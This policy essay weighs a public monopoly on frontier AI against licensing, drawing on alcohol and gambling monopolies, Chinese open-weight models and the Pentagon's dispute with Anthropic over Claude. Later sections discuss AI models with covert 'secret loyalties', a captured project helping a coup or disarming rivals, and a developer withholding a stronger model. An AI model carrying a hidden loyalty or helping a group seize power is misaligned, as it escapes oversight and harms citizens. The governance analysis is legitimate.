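American companies already use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation led by their chairmen, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment from American networks.

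AI models are harder to trace than telecoms equipment. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A monopoly on selling AI would therefore not cover this use unless it also applied to companies that run free models themselves.

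A government could partly enforce such a rule through the hardware that large models need. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed to half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people have that much at home, so most users would have to rent it, and a government could forbid cloud companies from running unapproved models of that size. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on a service provider's computers in the United States, where such a ban would apply.

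Criminals could still rent computers abroad, and smaller models need far less hardware. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A small model on an ordinary computer may be good enough for a companion chatbot. The people most determined to avoid the limits would probably leave the monopoly first, as many of Finland's heaviest gamblers did.

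The supply of free models may not last. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If developers stopped publishing strong models, an access monopoly would become much easier to enforce over time, though people would keep the copies they already had.

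American policy is moving the other way. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that the House committees want the United States to build competitive open models of its own, and that a bill in Congress would promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A government could not easily promote free downloads of frontier models while giving one agency the sole right to offer them.

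### What people would lose

People who lose access to a frontier model may lose help with their work, their studies or a medical problem. Companies could lose the means to find flaws in their own software, which would add to the harm the agency was trying to prevent.

This could happen because, as Hadshar and Davidson argue in a note for Forethought, competing companies have strong reasons to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and a single developer would not. They expect future AI to let people improve their lives in ways that today's chatbots cannot, so the loss would grow as models improved. Their argument is about a monopoly on development. Under an access monopoly, developers would still compete to make good models, but people would have to wait for one agency to approve the models.

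Delay could be the biggest drawback. It took about five months for an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. If the agency took that long to approve each model, by then people could download one about as good at that task for free. The wait would have held up law-abiding users without depriving criminals of much. A new wine, by contrast, is almost as useful if it reaches the shops five months late.

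Zhao's experiment allows a very rough estimate of what users could lose under a monopoly. Every participant was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so a million such people would value their access at no more than about $2.1 billion a year. If a monopoly reduced that value by a tenth, they would lose at most $208 million a year. To offset a loss of that size, the monopoly would have to lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by about two percentage points.

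That may be achievable for a model with no equivalent elsewhere, but not when attackers can download an equivalent. The estimate also leaves out everyone who would have refused the $40, and they presumably value AI most. The participants' working hours did not change significantly without AI, but hours do not measure how much they got done.

### Would licensing do as well?

A government could impose nearly all of the agency's rules on AI companies as licence conditions. It could require them to check identities, share a register of banned customers and the limits customers set for themselves, stop advertising, and show that their safeguards withstand common attacks. Germany's shared deposit limit for online gambling is a precedent for sharing limits across companies.

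Frontier AI companies should also be easier to supervise than Sweden's thousands of private beer sellers were. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an inspector could automatically send each one thousands of test requests. The many businesses that build products on those models would be harder to watch, but a public agency that supplied them would have the same problem.

A public seller has a clearer advantage where rules are hard to write. A regulator can ban advertisements through a licence, but cannot easily define how much a chatbot may flatter people or encourage them to keep talking. A public agency that gained nothing from longer conversations would have no reason to test the limits of such a rule or lobby against it.

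But developers would still design the chatbots. If the agency paid them for every message, they would profit from making their models hard to stop using, even though the agency's own managers would not. Brewers also want to sell more through Systembolaget, but beer cannot adapt to each drinker's mood as a chatbot can. The agency could pay each developer a flat fee instead, though developers would then have less reason to make their models useful.

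Hadshar and Davidson suggest something between a monopoly and a licensing system, in which there is a single developer but many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also bar the developer from paying for advertisements or lobbying. Users would have more choice than they would with a single seller. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government could easily reverse these rules, because the developer would not need them to survive, whereas a company with real competitors has to keep offering access or lose customers.

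## What would keep a public AI monopoly to its purpose?

A public AI monopoly would need strong outsiders to keep it to its purpose, such as a regulator with its own experts or other countries with a real vote in its decisions. Governments can limit their dependence on its revenue with rules that some alcohol and gambling monopolies already have. But frontier AI would also give its owner military and political power, and state liquor monopolies offer almost no evidence about how to restrain an owner who wants that power. All safeguards could fail if the monopoly became stronger than the institutions meant to enforce them.

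### What the owner would come to depend on

Revenue is the most familiar kind of dependence. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the US government would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The discussions were reported days after the government delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios points out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in the next such decision. If a delay took 2% off OpenAI's value, a 5% stake would lose about $850 million in value and a 50% stake about $8.5 billion.

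The "Intelsat for AGI" plan has the same problem. In Forethought's outline, the governments that shut out competitors would also share the profits, much as China's government does with cigarettes. The United States would have the most votes and 52% of the equity, so it would lose $26 billion, more than any other country, if a pause cost the project $50 billion in profit.

A public wealth fund would give citizens a similar interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI outlined a formal proposal for one in April 2026, according to Fortune. He modeled it on Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. If a safety rule cut a $1,000 yearly AI dividend by a tenth, each American would lose $100. Few people would campaign over $100 as hard as Finnish charities did over their gambling money, but politicians would notice that every voter had lost something.

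A finance ministry gains only money from cigarettes, but a government with sole control of frontier AI could gain a military advantage by using it for weapons, intelligence and surveillance. The government might therefore want stronger models quickly, even if it lost money on them.

The owner could also come to depend on contractors who know more than it does. MacAskill's project would hire companies to build its models, and the original Intelsat is a precedent. COMSAT, a private company established by the US government, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. But checking whether a satellite relays telephone calls is easier than checking whether an AI model is safe. "This is a fundamental black box," an appeals judge said at a hearing about Anthropic's model Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals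 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A ministry might be unable to judge whether its contractor needed more time or had tested a model properly. Employing the engineers directly would reduce this problem, but ministers would still know less than their staff.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may want to use a frontier model more freely than its developer allows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the terms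 to allow "all lawful uses".

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk and cut off from the Pentagon and its contractors. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

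The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might make Claude stop working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), officials cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology creates uncertainty for the military.

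Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

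Two courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

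The California judge noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. The judge also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court read the 2018 law more broadly and applied it. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and could limit what the military can do with the model. In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law covers deceptive sabotage, not restrictions that a company openly states and enforces.

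On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The panel's ruling still stood in late November.

Competition both helped and weakened Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic could refuse because it was an independent company with other customers. But Hegseth told its representatives that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns. If a public monopoly refused to allow autonomous weapons, the government could not turn to a competitor, but it could replace the monopoly's managers, unless the restrictions were in a law that neither the defence ministry nor the president could waive.

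### How a captured AI monopoly could help someone seize power

When tobacco interests capture a government, more people smoke, but voters may still be able to elect a different one. A captured AI monopoly could help a small group take that choice away. People planning a coup normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI could do much of the soldiers' and officials' work, their refusals would be less of an obstacle.

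In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson explain why a single project would make a coup easier. The project could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitors would force it to sell them. It would also work closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect a "secret loyalty", meaning that someone has covertly trained an AI system to serve a particular person or group.

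Several independent expert teams are more likely than one to find a secret loyalty in a model. If each team had a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that every team would miss it would fall from 70% with one team to about 17% with five. A monopoly could get this benefit without competing developers by giving several outside groups full access to its models. If the groups all used the same methods, though, they might all miss the same thing.

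Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI would in effect become a world government. The project would decide whose instructions its systems ultimately follow. If those systems improved themselves quickly enough, it might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building comparable AI.

That depends on progress being very fast, continuing for a long time and staying within one project, and nobody knows whether it will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably points out that concentrated power does not by itself mean catastrophe will follow. An argument has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Forethought's argument does explain this, but other countries could still catch up or threaten to withhold essential chipmaking equipment. A coup within one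 country would require a much smaller advantage.

### Safeguards from the older monopolies

A legal mandate to limit harm seems to work for the Nordic liquor shops, but Germany's lotteries had a similar mandate and still advertised heavily, and it was private betting agents who challenged them in court. An AI law would need to list specific duties, because a government could use a general duty of "safety" to justify either pausing development or speeding it up to stay ahead of China. The law would also need to let outsiders sue, since a monopoly on AI development might leave no private competitors to bring a case.

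Courts may be reluctant to intervene in a crisis. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

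The case for putting a health ministry in charge is weaker. Sweden's alcohol monopoly, which is under a finance ministry, has kept more of its trade than Finland's, which is under a health ministry. For AI, the equivalent might be a science ministry instead of a defence or finance ministry. That could help with routine decisions, such as what to charge users, but a president or prime minister could overrule the science minister when military power was at stake.

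Keeping revenue away from the operator is more promising. The profits of Finland's alcohol monopoly go into the general budget, and it never had a lobby of beneficiaries like the gambling monopoly's. For AI, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) recommends a separate fund that has few or no voting rights and isn't controlled by any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Officials deciding whether to approve a model would then have less reason to think about its profits.

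But Kalash would let the fund pay for worker retraining, schools and public computing, which could create the sort of lobby that Finland tried to weaken in 2024. It would be safer to put the money into the general budget and let parliament decide the grants separately. A consortium could also cap its members' returns, as Swedish law did with the Gothenburg companies, though governments might then invest less. Kalash also wants open tenders and full competition law, but those safeguards are meant for partly state-owned companies with competitors, and a monopoly would have no rival bidders.

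*State-ownership of tobacco industry* recommends a legal separation of roles. Thailand's health-led tobacco committee and Norway's gambling regulator, which fined the state monopoly over a broken self-exclusion tool, provide some evidence for that separation and for having an independent regulator. An AI regulator would need its own budget, computers and experts, and the power to stop a training run. It should also set the limits on other developers, which the MAGIC proposal has the monopoly do.

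Those experts would be hard to find. A Norwegian gambling inspector can check whether a self-exclusion button works, but AI inspectors may not know what to look for. If one body employs nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model, the regulator will have to recruit from it, and its inspectors may hope to go back. The regulator could bar them from returning for several years, but then fewer good engineers would want the job.

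Published audits can help outsiders notice problems, though their effect on harm is hard to isolate. Swedish law required audited accounts from the Gothenburg companies. An AI monopoly could publish these too, along with its test results, accidents, use of computing power and the number of government requests it had refused. Military use would be much harder to check. The version of Claude made for national security users records how risky their prompts seem, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An auditor would therefore need the military's records as well as the developer's, and most of the findings would probably be secret.

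Sweden also separates retail from production, so Systembolaget has no drinks of its own to promote. The separation did not stop suppliers from bribing Systembolaget's managers. Hadshar and Davidson propose a similar division for AI, with a single developer and many competing sellers. The developer would have to share models close to its best, so more people would know enough to notice faults. But it could secretly keep a much stronger model for itself, whereas a drinks producer has no comparable reason to withhold its best product.

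### Safeguards designed for AI

Giving several countries a vote should make it harder for one leader to take over the project, because the other members could oppose a country that became authoritarian. Forethought's note on world government favours giving each country a fixed number of votes, partly because advanced AI might let a country quickly add digital citizens and so gain votes if votes were allocated by population.

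The votes would mean little if one country had all the computers and could ignore the result. Members could put data centres in several countries and require approval from more than one government before anyone could run the strongest models. Adding members strengthens the checks inside the consortium but can leave fewer outsiders able to restrain it. If it included every country that makes essential chip equipment, for example, no country outside it could threaten to cut off the supply.

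Governments could also limit what the project may do. Besides a ban on advertising and lobbying, Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting its right to make money or invest in media companies. A regulator could check most of this from the project's accounts. The regulator would find it harder to detect influence through the product itself, for example if a model gave ministers slightly biased advice about how to regulate AI.

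Companies that adapt and sell the project's models would still depend on the project for each new model. Hadshar and Davidson also propose a stronger check, which is to make a leading developer sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. If that computing power grew tenfold every year, the others would be about a year behind. If it grew tenfold every three months, they would be three months behind, but the leader could gain far more in that time than it could today. The rule would also weaken the development monopoly and give thieves more copies to steal.

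An expiry date would give governments a chance to correct mistakes. Forethought's note recommends a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did. Its reason is that nobody can yet design good institutions for a world with AGI.

But a project facing a deadline, like a Swedish publican with an expiring licence, might rush to finish a powerful model before its members could close it. Its powers should at least lapse automatically unless the members renew them, because if every member had to agree to end the project, one government that benefited from it could keep it going.

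### Could the monopoly ignore its safeguards?

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring these checks once it had enormous power. They have not seen a convincing plan for preventing this, and the evidence from the older monopolies doesn't provide one either. Systembolaget had no means of resisting when Swedish courts convicted its managers, but an AI monopoly that controlled much of a country's military and administration might be able to resist.

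Checks are more likely to work if outsiders can use them without the project's help. A chipmaker can stop deliveries, for example, and a foreign government can shut down a data centre on its territory. Those threats matter most while the project still needs new chips and data centres. A court order gives less protection if the project has to carry it out itself.

Private developers pose a similar problem. Forethought's note on world government argues that a private company would by default build AGI that answered to its chief executive or its board. Companies' rules are not designed for political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board, or ignore it once AGI was built. The note therefore favours a project led by several democratic governments if the first developer is likely to become a world government, though it does not claim that such a project is best overall.

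The same note also gives a reason to fear a government project more than a private one. A company's government starts with far more physical force than the company, and can monitor it or take it over. When the government owns the project, only other countries may be strong enough to intervene. According to the note, governments are likely to take over a private project anyway, probably in haste and without allies, which is a reason to prepare a better arrangement.

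The disagreement depends partly on whether one developer will pull far ahead whatever governments do. If so, a consortium with real checks is probably safer than a single company. If several developers can stay close in capability, governments have more reason to keep them separate, because each can expose the others' misconduct and none has all the best models.
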